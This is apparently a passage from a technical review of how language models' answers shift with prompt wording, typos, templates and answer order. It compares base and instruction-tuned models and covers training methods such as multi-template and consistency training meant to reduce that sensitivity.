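Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this preference directly. They gave 43 base and tuned models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions were about facts such as sex, income and health insurance. Instead of sampling answers, they read off the probability of each answer letter, and they repeated each question with the options in different orders while the letters stayed in alphabetical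 order. They defined a model's *A-bias* as

$$P(\text{A})-\frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of choosing A over all the orders and $k$ is the number of options. A model with no preference among the letters scores zero, because each answer spends an equal share of the time next to each letter. On a two-option question, a model that picks A 80% of the time scores 0.30.

All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models, so tuning didn't remove the dependence on labels for these questions.

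Tuning did make the answers depend more on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each answer's probability over the different orders of the answer choices, which cancels the preference for particular letters. The base models' averaged answers were close to evenly split on every question. An even split makes sense for a question about a person's sex, but not for one about whether the person gave birth in the past year, since most people answer No. The tuned models' answers varied much more from question to question, but most of these models came no closer to the census figures.

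The two studies' results are not fully consistent. If tuned models prefer A as strongly as base models do, the chat versions of Llama 2 should also have had large negative scores on allow/forbid, but they didn't. The base models may have been favouring "Yes" rather than the letter A. In Tjuatja and colleagues' published allow/forbid example, A is "Yes" in both forms, so a preference for "Yes" would look the same as a preference for A.

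Base models' answers depend only weakly on the question, which may also explain the result for typos. If a model picks A 80% of the time whatever the question is, scrambling the question won't change its answers. If a model's answers do depend on the question, they are more likely to change when the text becomes hard to read. The chat models' greater sensitivity to noise could therefore be a side effect of an improvement, since tuning made their answers depend more on the question. Users who type badly will still get less stable answers from them.

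Base models also rarely answered the survey questions. Tjuatja and colleagues sampled single tokens until they had 50 valid letters. This took almost 7,000 tokens on average for the smallest base model, so fewer than 1% of its outputs were valid. The largest chat model needed about 200. The base model results therefore cover only the rare cases in which the models gave a letter, and the models might answer differently if the prompt suited them better.

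### Rewordings that changed the question

Some of Tjuatja and colleagues' question pairs do not preserve intent, because a good answer to one version can be a bad answer to the other. One original question asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version uses "Wouldn't you agree" to ask whether the country is more united now. Someone who thinks nothing has changed has to choose "more united" or "more divided" in the first version but can truthfully answer "No" to the second.

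Their allow/forbid example changes even more, replacing the whole claim where Rugg changed one verb in the question about speeches against democracy. The original asks whether voting is a privilege that comes with responsibilities and that the country can limit if citizens don't meet some requirements. The new version asks whether voting is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". A person who considers voting a right but would suspend it for prisoners might answer No to both, which would count as a wording effect.

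Adding a "don't know" or middle option also changes the available answers, so a model with no opinion should use the new option. Of the five changes, only reversing the answer order clearly leaves the request the same. Chat models had smaller average shifts under that change at all three sizes. This is the best evidence in this experiment that tuning reduced sensitivity, although shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

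Braun also objected to the "wouldn't you agree" wording, because it is often unclear whether answering Yes to a negative question means agreeing or disagreeing. Braun's own experiment therefore used plainer wordings and kept a "don't you agree" question only for comparison. A neutral question named two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. Three others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. Five tuned models answered 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish, and the experiment included no base models.

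In English, all five models rejected the first option more often on the plain yes/no question than on the neutral question. For example, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 when the question offered two options, but answered No 2,145 times to the yes/no question. The increase ranged from 31% to 203% across models. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concluded that in English, models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts for the agree and disagree questions don't support this. A respondent with a consistent view should answer No to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of all answers should be No. These are the English results, out of 3,394 questions in each form:

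| Model | No to "Do you agree?" | No to "Do you disagree?" | Share of No in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |

Four of the five models answered Yes more often than No. Llama 3.3 must have answered Yes to both forms of at least 1,020 questions, each time both agreeing and disagreeing with the same statement. Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing the number of Noes to "Do you disagree?" with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral wording. But answering No to "Do you disagree?" amounts to choosing the first option, so an increase on that comparison doesn't show a preference for the word "No".

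All five models rejected the statement more often in both the "agree" form (by answering No) and the "disagree" form (by answering Yes) than in the neutral wording. A preference for the first option could explain part of this difference, because the neutral question always named the statement's option first. The contradictions exist whether or not that preference contributed, and some are large. Huang's later test on moral questions also uses both directions of a question to separate a preference for a word from a judgement.

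*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards the word "yes" and others towards "no". Such preferences were a problem in the models of 2023 and persist in current tuned and reasoning models.

### Newer tuned models and the World Values Survey

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) extended the survey approach to newer models. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and changed each in ten ways, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and reversed answer options. A language model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and the researchers checked them by hand. Nine models answered every version 25 times, giving 167,400 simulated interviews.

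All nine models chose an answer more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was only 5% in one model, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was last. This is compatible with the preference for A that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, because in their experiment the letters stayed in order while the answers moved. Here each answer kept its number when it moved, so the effect comes from the answer's position rather than its label.

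Rupprecht and colleagues also measured how often a change left a model's 25 answers with exactly the same distribution as before. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, list the results in full. For the four tuned models from the Llama 3 family, the percentages of questions with an unchanged distribution were:

| Change | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped in a word | 11 | 16 | 31 | 76 |
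| Letters replaced at random | 5 | 10 | 32 | 52 |
| Synonyms | 13 | 23 | 32 | 58 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 10 | 16 | 66 |
| Answer options reversed | 0 | 10 | 8 | 50 |

The largest model looks far more robust, but a model also scores better on this measure if it picks the same option more consistently. Suppose a question has two options and rewording it has no effect. If the model picks each option half the time, two batches of 25 answers will have exactly the same split only 11% of the time. If it picks one option 98% of the time, the splits will match 46% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues repeated identical prompts and found that the smaller models' answers varied more, so the gap between sizes must partly reflect this random variation.

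All nine models are tuned, and Rupprecht and colleagues say that how base models would behave is an open question.

### Base and tuned models reading the same descriptions

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, October 2026) compares matching base and tuned models on survey material, but it changes the facts in a question, not the wording. It uses *vignettes*, short descriptions of a person in which details such as gender or occupation vary independently. In one task, people and models were asked to imagine being a landlord and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a home. The eleven models included five pairs of base and tuned versions.

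Tuning made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 more sensitive to changes in detail, but made the 70-billion-parameter version less sensitive. Changing any one detail moved the smaller base model's rating by at most 0.01 points, while its tuned version gave waiters 0.10 points less than civil engineers and trans women 0.08 more than men. The larger base model gave waiters 0.12 points less than civil engineers and trans women 0.18 less than men. Tuning shrank the gap for waiters to 0.05 and reversed the gap for trans women, so that they got 0.05 more than men, whereas people gave them 0.21 less.

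Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger polite behaviour that the models learned in post-training, but they didn't follow any model through its training to check. If they are right, tuning can make a model more sensitive to particular words, and a rewording that mentions the same fact less directly might change its answer. The vignettes can't test this because they never describe the same applicant in two ways. The base models also gave many invalid answers, so they provided far less usable data than the tuned models.

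## Released base models compared with their tuned versions

Many developers release both a base language model and the tuned model they made from it. Anyone who can run both can give them the same reworded prompts and compare how much their answers change. This way of studying tuning is cheap because the developer has already paid for the training. But the comparison measures the combined effect of everything the developer did between the two versions, and developers rarely publish all of it.

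### Templates, typos and paraphrases

Chatterjee and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 using their index, POSIX, which is higher when the probabilities of a model's responses change more between wordings. They produced 60 variants of each question: 20 with typos, 20 paraphrased by GPT-3.5 and 20 with different templates. The templates changed only the layout, for example by replacing "Q:" with "QUESTION:" or doubling the colon. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and Alpaca, a collection of open-ended requests such as "Describe the best way to store fresh berries."

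Each cell gives the index for the base model and then for its tuned version:

| Pair | Multiple choice: typos | Multiple choice: templates | Multiple choice: paraphrases | Open-ended: typos | Open-ended: templates | Open-ended: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 → 0.08 | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.09 → 0.09 | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
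| Mistral 7B | 0.07 → 0.11 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.20 → 0.53 | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The tuned model was less sensitive to templates than the base model in six of the eight comparisons, and more sensitive in only one, Mistral on multiple-choice questions. It was usually more sensitive to typos and paraphrases, and on open-ended requests it was more sensitive to both in every pair. An index of 0.25 means that a paraphrase typically changes the probability of each token in the response by a factor of 1.3, and an index of 0.66 means a factor of 1.9.

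The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 shows the same split. On open-ended requests, its index fell from 0.18 to 0.13 for templates and rose from 0.23 to 0.59 for paraphrases.

Tuning did not always make models less sensitive to layout. When Chatterjee and colleagues tried new templates on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the tuned version was more sensitive in four of five pairs. The index for Llama 2 7B rose from 0.73 to 0.99. Mistral was again the exception, and its index fell from 0.97 to 0.54. So the effect of tuning depends on the task and the model as well as on the kind of rewording. The rise from 0.25 to 0.66 on 5,000 open-ended requests is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for any general claim about tuning still comes from only three model families.

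### One worked example changes the result

These prompts contained no worked examples, which puts base models at a disadvantage, because they have little to show them what kind of text should come next. Chatterjee and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test for two pairs with one solved question in the prompt:

| Change | Llama 2 7B, no example | Llama 2 7B, one example | Mistral 7B, no example | Mistral 7B, one example |
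|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| Templates | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.51 → 0.36 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.20 → 1.39 |
| Paraphrases | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.05 → 0.09 |

The example made all four models less sensitive, but it generally helped the base models more. With it, the base model was less sensitive than its tuned version in five of the six comparisons, including Llama 2 on paraphrases, where tuning had given a small improvement without the example. Some of tuning's apparent benefit on multiple-choice questions may therefore come from teaching the model the expected format, which a single example also does.

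In newer studies, researchers often give examples to the base model alone. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from each stage of training, and prompts the base versions with three examples because they tend to be unstable when asked directly. This is sensible for studying how similar models' outputs are, but it would favour the base model in a study of wording.

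### Instruction tuning without preference training

Most of the tuned models in the first table had been through both instruction tuning and preference training. To separate the two, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned the Llama 2 and Mistral base models on the FLAN dataset alone. For Llama 2 7B, the index came out as follows:

| Questions and change | Base | FLAN only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
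| Multiple choice, typos | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, templates | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Multiple choice, paraphrases | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Open-ended, typos | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Open-ended, templates | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Open-ended, paraphrases | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

FLAN reduced sensitivity to multiple-choice templates far more than the chat training did. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this to the FLAN dataset, which contains many multiple-choice questions in many templates. They say the chat versions are generally less sensitive than the FLAN ones, with templates on MMLU as the only exception. Their figures show a second exception for paraphrases of open-ended requests, where FLAN barely changed the sensitivity index and the chat version's index is more than twice as high.

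That rise may not come from preference training, because the chat version also learned from different instruction data. The same four authors later found that sensitivity can rise without preference training. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tuned five base models on each of three instruction datasets. With the standard training objective, the tuned model was often more sensitive than its base model to rewordings of Alpaca requests. For Llama 3 8B, this happened with all three datasets.

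### Phrasings that the training never covered

FLAN's success with templates may not extend to kinds of wording that a model wasn't tuned on. Sun, Shaib and Wallace collected 319 new instructions for *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. Models lost an average of 2.2 to 5.6 points with these instructions, but the loss varied widely between tasks. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, while a Llama model tuned on the Alpaca data fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks with several categories to choose from.

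Accuracy also varied more among the new phrasings. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a model tuned on an expanded version of FLAN, the standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.1 points across phrasings seen in training and 5.2 across new ones. A researcher who tested only wordings from the training data would therefore miss more than half of the variation found with new ones. Across Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy on new phrasings didn't shrink with size.

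In a further test on seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. For a language-identification task, for instance, the wrong instruction asked which category a set of four words belongs to. This is evidence against the idea that the model had learned to work out what the user wants.

Sun, Shaib and Wallace also tried a remedy. They placed a few trainable vectors, called a *soft prompt*, in front of the input and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the vectors to minimise

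$$L=(1-\lambda)L_{CE}+\lambda L_{KL}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual next-token loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. $L_{KL}$ measures how far the model's token probabilities under a paraphrased instruction differ from those under the original, and is zero when they are identical. Ordinary instruction tuning has no term like this.

Adding a soft prompt trained with $L_{KL}$, a loss term that compares wordings, raised the Alpaca model's accuracy on new phrasings of BIG-bench tasks from 42.9% to 46.6%. The gap between its accuracy on familiar and new phrasings shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3. For the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the gap shrank from 4.2 points to 2.2. The soft prompt had almost no effect when trained without $L_{KL}$, so the gain came from comparing wordings and not from the extra examples. Training the whole Flan-T5 model on the paraphrases in the usual way lowered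 its accuracy on new phrasings by more than nine points.

None of this involved a base model. A tuned model that loses five points on unfamiliar instructions might still be less sensitive to wording than its base model.

### Larger and better models

Chatterjee and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to wording. Zhuo and colleagues got mixed results when they gave eight tuned models 12 prompts for each question on four benchmarks. They measured sensitivity with the ProSA score, the average difference in answer quality between wordings. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive, but the next two models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. The Qwen1.5 models all scored about the same, although they ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

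A more capable model can also be more sensitive to wording. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved 79.8% and had a ProSA score of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B solved 70.8% and scored 0.07. Zhuo and colleagues looked at individual problems and found that Llama 3 tended to fail the hard ones whatever the wording, whereas GPT-4o often solved them in only some wordings. ProSA tested no base models, but tuning could also increase sensitivity if it enables a model to solve new problems in only some wordings.

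### Pairs from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons also disagree. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how words jointly influence the output and found tuned models less sensitive than base models. Two studies of damaged text reached opposite conclusions.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos at rates of up to 70% and found tuned models more accurate than base models but no more robust. At a rate of 40%, the tuned Gemma models' score on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, fell from about 48 to 33. In many cases, tuned models lost at least as many points as their base versions. Comparing points lost makes the tuned models look slightly worse because they started with higher scores. The tuned Gemma models lost 31% of their score, and a base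 model that started at 24 and lost the same share would drop only 7.5 points.

*LANTERN* (2026) tested altered prompts on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey instructions that a program can verify. Accuracy fell by 2.85% on average, and the tuned models were less affected than the base models. The task may explain the difference, since base models haven't learned to follow instructions.

*One Token Away from Collapse* compared base and tuned models under constraints that change the request, not just its wording. The contrast was largest in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the constraints cut the quality of the tuned model's answers by 48.1% and improved the base model's by 7.1%.

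The comparison between a base model and its tuned version can depend on the prompt's wording. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured how well models' answers distinguish between categories of text, using pairs from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and other recent families. Tuning appeared to make the answers significantly worse in six cases, but three of these declines did not hold up when the researchers changed the prompt. With textbook summaries, for example, the change for Qwen3 was −0.57 with the original prompt and +0.10 when the question came before the text. A study that measures the effect of tuning with only one prompt therefore has the same weakness as a poll that words its question only one way.

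### Chat formats and unusable answers

Most tuned models are built to take prompts in a *chat format*, in which special markers show where the user's message begins and ends. A base model may not handle this format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when the prompt contained these markers. A researcher can give both models plain text, which is not the tuned model's usual format, or give each model its own format, which mixes the effect of the format with the effect of tuning.

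The templates Chatterjee and colleagues list are all plain text, with labels such as "Q:" and "A:". Their tuned models may have been more sensitive to wording in this unfamiliar layout than they would be in a chatbot, but the figures don't measure any such difference.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) has a better design because it tests both the base and tuned models in both formats, although it studies decisions in dialogues rather than wording sensitivity. Applied to rewording, this design would show the effect of tuning within each format and the effect of format within each model.

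The chat format can make a model's answers much less varied. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models wrote a metaphor about time. With the chat format, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the same models also compared time to mirrors, architects and shadows. Someone who compared a base model in plain text with a tuned model in chat format could easily attribute all of the narrowing to tuning, even if the format caused some of it.

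Base models also give more invalid answers, which can't be scored. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional stories sway decisions that should follow rules. The base version of Qwen3 8B gave an invalid answer in 68.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for two tuned models. The stories changed its approval rate by −2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −17.6 to +13.9. That interval is wide and includes zero, so the stories may have had no effect on the base model, but *The Paradox of Robustness* takes the result as evidence that robustness comes from tuning. The two tuned models also came from other families, so the comparison would mix tuning with other differences even if every answer had been valid.

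### Could the rise on open-ended requests be harmless?

Chatterjee and colleagues warn that POSIX can be high even when two responses say the same thing in different words. So the rise from 0.25 to 0.66 for Llama 2 doesn't necessarily mean that the chat version gives different advice when someone rephrases a request.

Sharper probabilities alone could produce such a rise. Suppose that a 30-token response about storing berries contains five places where the model picks between two synonyms, such as "keep" and "store". The model gives the first synonym a probability of 0.6 each time after one paraphrase of the prompt, and 0.4 after another. If the other tokens' probabilities don't change, the index is 0.07. If tuning sharpens the synonym probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, the index is 0.65, even though the advice about berries is the same.

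The same sharpening lowers the index when the model's top response is the same under both wordings. This is more likely with a new template, which doesn't change the words of the request. The same change in confidence could therefore lower the index for templates and raise it for paraphrases, even if the model interprets requests exactly as before.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning left the probabilities of the reference responses in one dataset nearly unchanged, except in Mistral. But POSIX uses the model's own responses, and tuning can make those much more probable without changing the probabilities of reference responses. They also tuned the models themselves instead of measuring the released chat versions. However, Zhuo and colleagues found that three tuned models were most confident on the multiple-choice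 questions where rewording had the least effect, which fits the idea that confidence suppresses visible changes when the different wordings favor the same answer.

A change of style could also raise the index. If a chat model opens by restating the request, a paraphrase of the request will change the opening even when the substance of the response stays the same. Chatterjee and colleagues generated only 30 tokens per open-ended response, so such an opening would take up much of each one.

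Longer responses are unlikely to have caused the rise, because of that limit and because POSIX divides by length. Length would matter more in a study that checked whether two responses were word-for-word identical. If each token had a 1% chance of differing, two 30-token responses would match 74% of the time and two 300-token responses 5% of the time.

Higher accuracy is an even less likely cause, because POSIX doesn't measure whether a response is right, and requests like these have no single right answer. Accuracy matters more on the multiple-choice questions, where a model that can identify the right answer tends to choose it however the question is worded.

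Some of the rise may reflect better understanding, because a few of the paraphrases change what the user is asking for. For example, the paraphrases of "How much do you know about Buddhism?" include "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" and "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?" A short yes is a fair answer to the first paraphrase but not to the second, which asks for an explanation. A model that follows the user's intent should answer the two differently, and POSIX counts that difference as sensitivity.

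ProSA includes open-ended requests and a grader that scores the quality of each response, which gives a rough idea of whether the content changes. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of fairly simple requests, rewording changed the quality of the tuned Llama 3 8B's responses by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average gap of 0.167 between that model and the 70-billion-parameter version. So rewording made little difference to quality on simple requests, although this model's index for paraphrases had risen with tuning.

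On Arena Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the change was 0.266, almost as large as the 0.275 gap between the two sizes of Llama 3. Some of that change could be noise, since Zhuo and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary when the wording stays the same.

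## Training experiments that measure sensitivity before and after

A controlled experiment can show which training step changed a model's sensitivity to wording, which comparing released models can't do. The researcher takes one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), measures its sensitivity, trains it on known data and measures again with the same questions and wordings. Nothing else has changed, so the training must have caused any difference beyond noise. If the researcher trains two copies in ways that differ in only one respect, comparing them shows the effect of that difference.

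The results of training depend partly on chance, because the program shuffles the examples and often sets some starting values at random. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the results vary. The conclusion also applies only to the training recipe tested, since a short run on a small model may not have the same effect as a company's much longer post-training.

### Training on one fixed instruction

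In August 2026, Choi reported an experiment of this kind on passage ranking. The model reads a search query and a passage, and the gap between its log probabilities for "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" determines how high the passage ranks. Choi scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of this score across ten wordings of the instruction.

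The training used 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, always with the same instruction, which was not one of the ten test wordings. Choi repeated it with a short instruction and with a detailed one that defines relevance strictly, using three random seeds for each. These are the sensitivities for three sizes of Qwen3, averaged over the seeds:

| Model | Before training | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
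|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

At the two smaller sizes, sensitivity fell by 54% to 71%. The rankings also improved. The smallest model's average score rose from 0.37 to about 0.5, and its score with the worst wording rose from 0.20 to 0.48 with the short instruction.

Choi resampled the test queries 10,000 times to see how much the results depended on which queries were used. The 95% intervals for the changes at 1.7B and 4B all lie below zero. At 8B they include zero for both instructions, from −0.015 to 0.003 for the short one and from −0.007 to 0.017 for the detailed one. But the difference between these two changes was 0.010, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.017, and it had the same sign with every seed. The difference can be estimated more precisely than either change because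 both start from the same "before" score, whose uncertainty cancels out. A third instruction, also stricter than the short one, differed from it by almost the same amount.

Much of the apparent rise in sensitivity at 8B comes from one test wording: "Does the passage answer the query? Respond with 'Relevant' or 'Irrelevant'." Training on the detailed instruction lowered the score for this wording from 0.702 to 0.690, while the average score rose. Without this wording, the standard deviation of the published scores is about 0.013 before and after training. Training on the short instruction still gives a lower standard deviation on the remaining nine wordings, about 0.007. Choi's intervals account for chance variation in the queries but not in the choice of wordings, and ten wordings is a small sample.

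Models from other families gave weaker results. In Gemma 2 9B, sensitivity fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with the short instruction and to 0.0083 with the detailed one. The direction is the same as in Qwen3 8B, but the interval for the difference includes zero. In Mistral 7B, sensitivity barely changed, from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with the short instruction and 0.0155 with the detailed one.

Every checkpoint that Choi started from had already been instruction-tuned, so these results show only the effect of further training on a single task. Even that effect may depend on the scoring. In a second experiment on product search, the direction of the change varied with how Choi read the model's answers.

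Sensitivity to new wordings fell even though the training never varied the wording. Choi does not identify the cause. The model may have learned to recognise the task from the query and passage, and so come to rely less on the instruction. If so, it might also respond less to an instruction that changed the task, which Choi did not test.

### Counting some tokens less

Chatterjee and colleagues began with true base models in their 2025 study of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Instruction tuning normally computes the loss on the response alone. The model reads the prompt, but its predictions of the prompt's own tokens don't count. They introduced a weight for each part. For a prompt with tokens $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and a response with tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the loss is

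$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln P(p_j\mid p_{<j})+\lambda_r\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln P(r_j\mid p,r_{<j})\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The standard loss has $\lambda_p=0$ and $\lambda_r=1$. Setting both weights to 1 amounts to continuing the base model's original training on the new text.

Researchers tried 35 combinations of loss weights on five base models and three instruction datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. They then measured sensitivity with POSIX, an index based on response probabilities, on versions of 5,000 open-ended requests with typos, paraphrases or format changes. The standard loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only 1 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. This doesn't show that the standard loss is worse than the others, because if all 35 combinations were equally good, each would come first in fewer than 1 of the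 15 pairings on average.

More importantly, the standard loss often left a model more sensitive than its base model, and lower weights on the response consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that a full weight on the response encourages a model to memorise response patterns. They also found that standard tuning lowered the probability the model assigned to the prompts, which they think may harm its understanding of instructions.

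The benefit of a low response weight may have a simpler explanation. When $\lambda_p$ is zero, lowering $\lambda_r$ multiplies the whole loss by a constant. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as a lower learning rate, so the model ends up closer to its base version. The model may also be less confident in its responses, and lower confidence alone can reduce POSIX. Measuring the flip rate or grading the quality of the answers would help to separate these possibilities.

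The lower weight can also reduce performance in conversation. On two conversation benchmarks, a response weight of at least 0.6 worked best in 18 of 30 cases. On IFEval's checkable instructions, a weight below 0.4 worked best in 9 of 15. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate weight as a compromise. They also put the models through preference training and found that the gains in benchmark scores remained, but they reported sensitivity only for the models before that stage.

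### Several wordings instead of one

A more direct approach is to train the model on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tried this with the base models Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. They trained the models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with kinds of task not included in training. Their main score was Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the expected answer appears, in order, in the generated one.

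Most of these base models couldn't do the tasks. Llama 3.2 1B had an average score of 0.051 before any tuning, and only Qwen3 8B scored above 0.1. A model that fails with every template looks stable, so we learn little from comparing the gap before and after tuning. It is more useful to compare a copy trained on one template per dataset with a copy trained on many.

Training on many templates helped the small models most. Sadrieh and Štefánik got their most reliable results by using only one template in each batch. This raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. To check whether extra training steps explained the gain, they also trained models on a single template for longer, and these still did worse. But on Llama 3.1 8B, several of the multi-template methods lowered the score on the worst template.

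Even with the better methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of performance. Scores in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), help explain the size of this gap. Some test templates require the same answer in different words, and a model loses points if it gives the right answer in the wrong words. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on shuffled templates, the gap was 31 points across all test templates but only 13 across those that require identically worded answers. Some of that reduction comes from comparing fewer templates, but the 31-point gap includes failures to use the requested answer format as well as sensitivity to the wording of the question.

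The thesis's results also differ from the September paper's on how to arrange the templates. In the thesis, shuffling them gave the highest average score for three of the four models, and using one template per batch did so only for Llama 3.2 1B. Scores varied a lot between the two studies, though their set-ups differed only slightly. Qwen3 8B trained on a single template averaged 0.634 in the September paper but between 0.50 and 0.58 in the thesis, depending on the template. The differences between schedules are mostly smaller than this gap, so neither ranking seems reliable.

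A dataset with five templates takes five times as many training steps as the same dataset with one, and each added template helps less than the one before. A single well-chosen template can't replace several, because the best template for one model is often not the best for another.

### Penalties for treating equivalent prompts differently

Showing a model several wordings doesn't directly require it to treat them alike. Two methods from 2024 add that requirement to the loss. PPCL, a form of *consistency training*, compares the model's output probabilities under two wordings:

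$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(\bar p_1,\bar p_2)$$

$L_{CE}$ is the usual next-token loss for both wordings. $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the model's token probabilities under each wording, averaged over the response. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

CoIN, a form of *contrastive training*, works on the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes at each token. It compares a prompt with another wording of the same question and with prompts that contain different questions. The added loss is

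$$L_{con}=-\ln\frac{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum e^{s(h,h^-)/\tau}}$$

where $h$ is the internal state for the original prompt, $h^+$ the state for its rewording and each $h^-$ a state for a different question. The function $s$ measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the rewording is much more similar to the original than the other questions are. Some of those other questions use the same template as the original, so the model can't succeed by matching the words of the instruction.

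Sadrieh and Štefánik found that neither CoIN nor PPCL reliably beat ordinary training on several templates. CoIN had the best average score on Qwen3 8B but on none of the other three models. In the thesis, PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B, where it raised the score on the worst template to 0.563, compared with 0.523 for shuffled templates. On both Qwen models, PPCL did worse than ordinary training on the first template of each dataset.

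Both methods changed what they were designed to change, at least during training. With CoIN, rewordings of the same question became more similar to one another than to other questions by 0.74 to 0.79 on the similarity scale, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. This was measured at the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss. At the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any answer, CoIN's advantage almost disappeared. This is unsurprising because the rewordings in CoIN's training groups share an answer, while the other questions have different ones. A model could therefore reduce the loss partly by representing the answer, without learning that two instructions mean the same thing.

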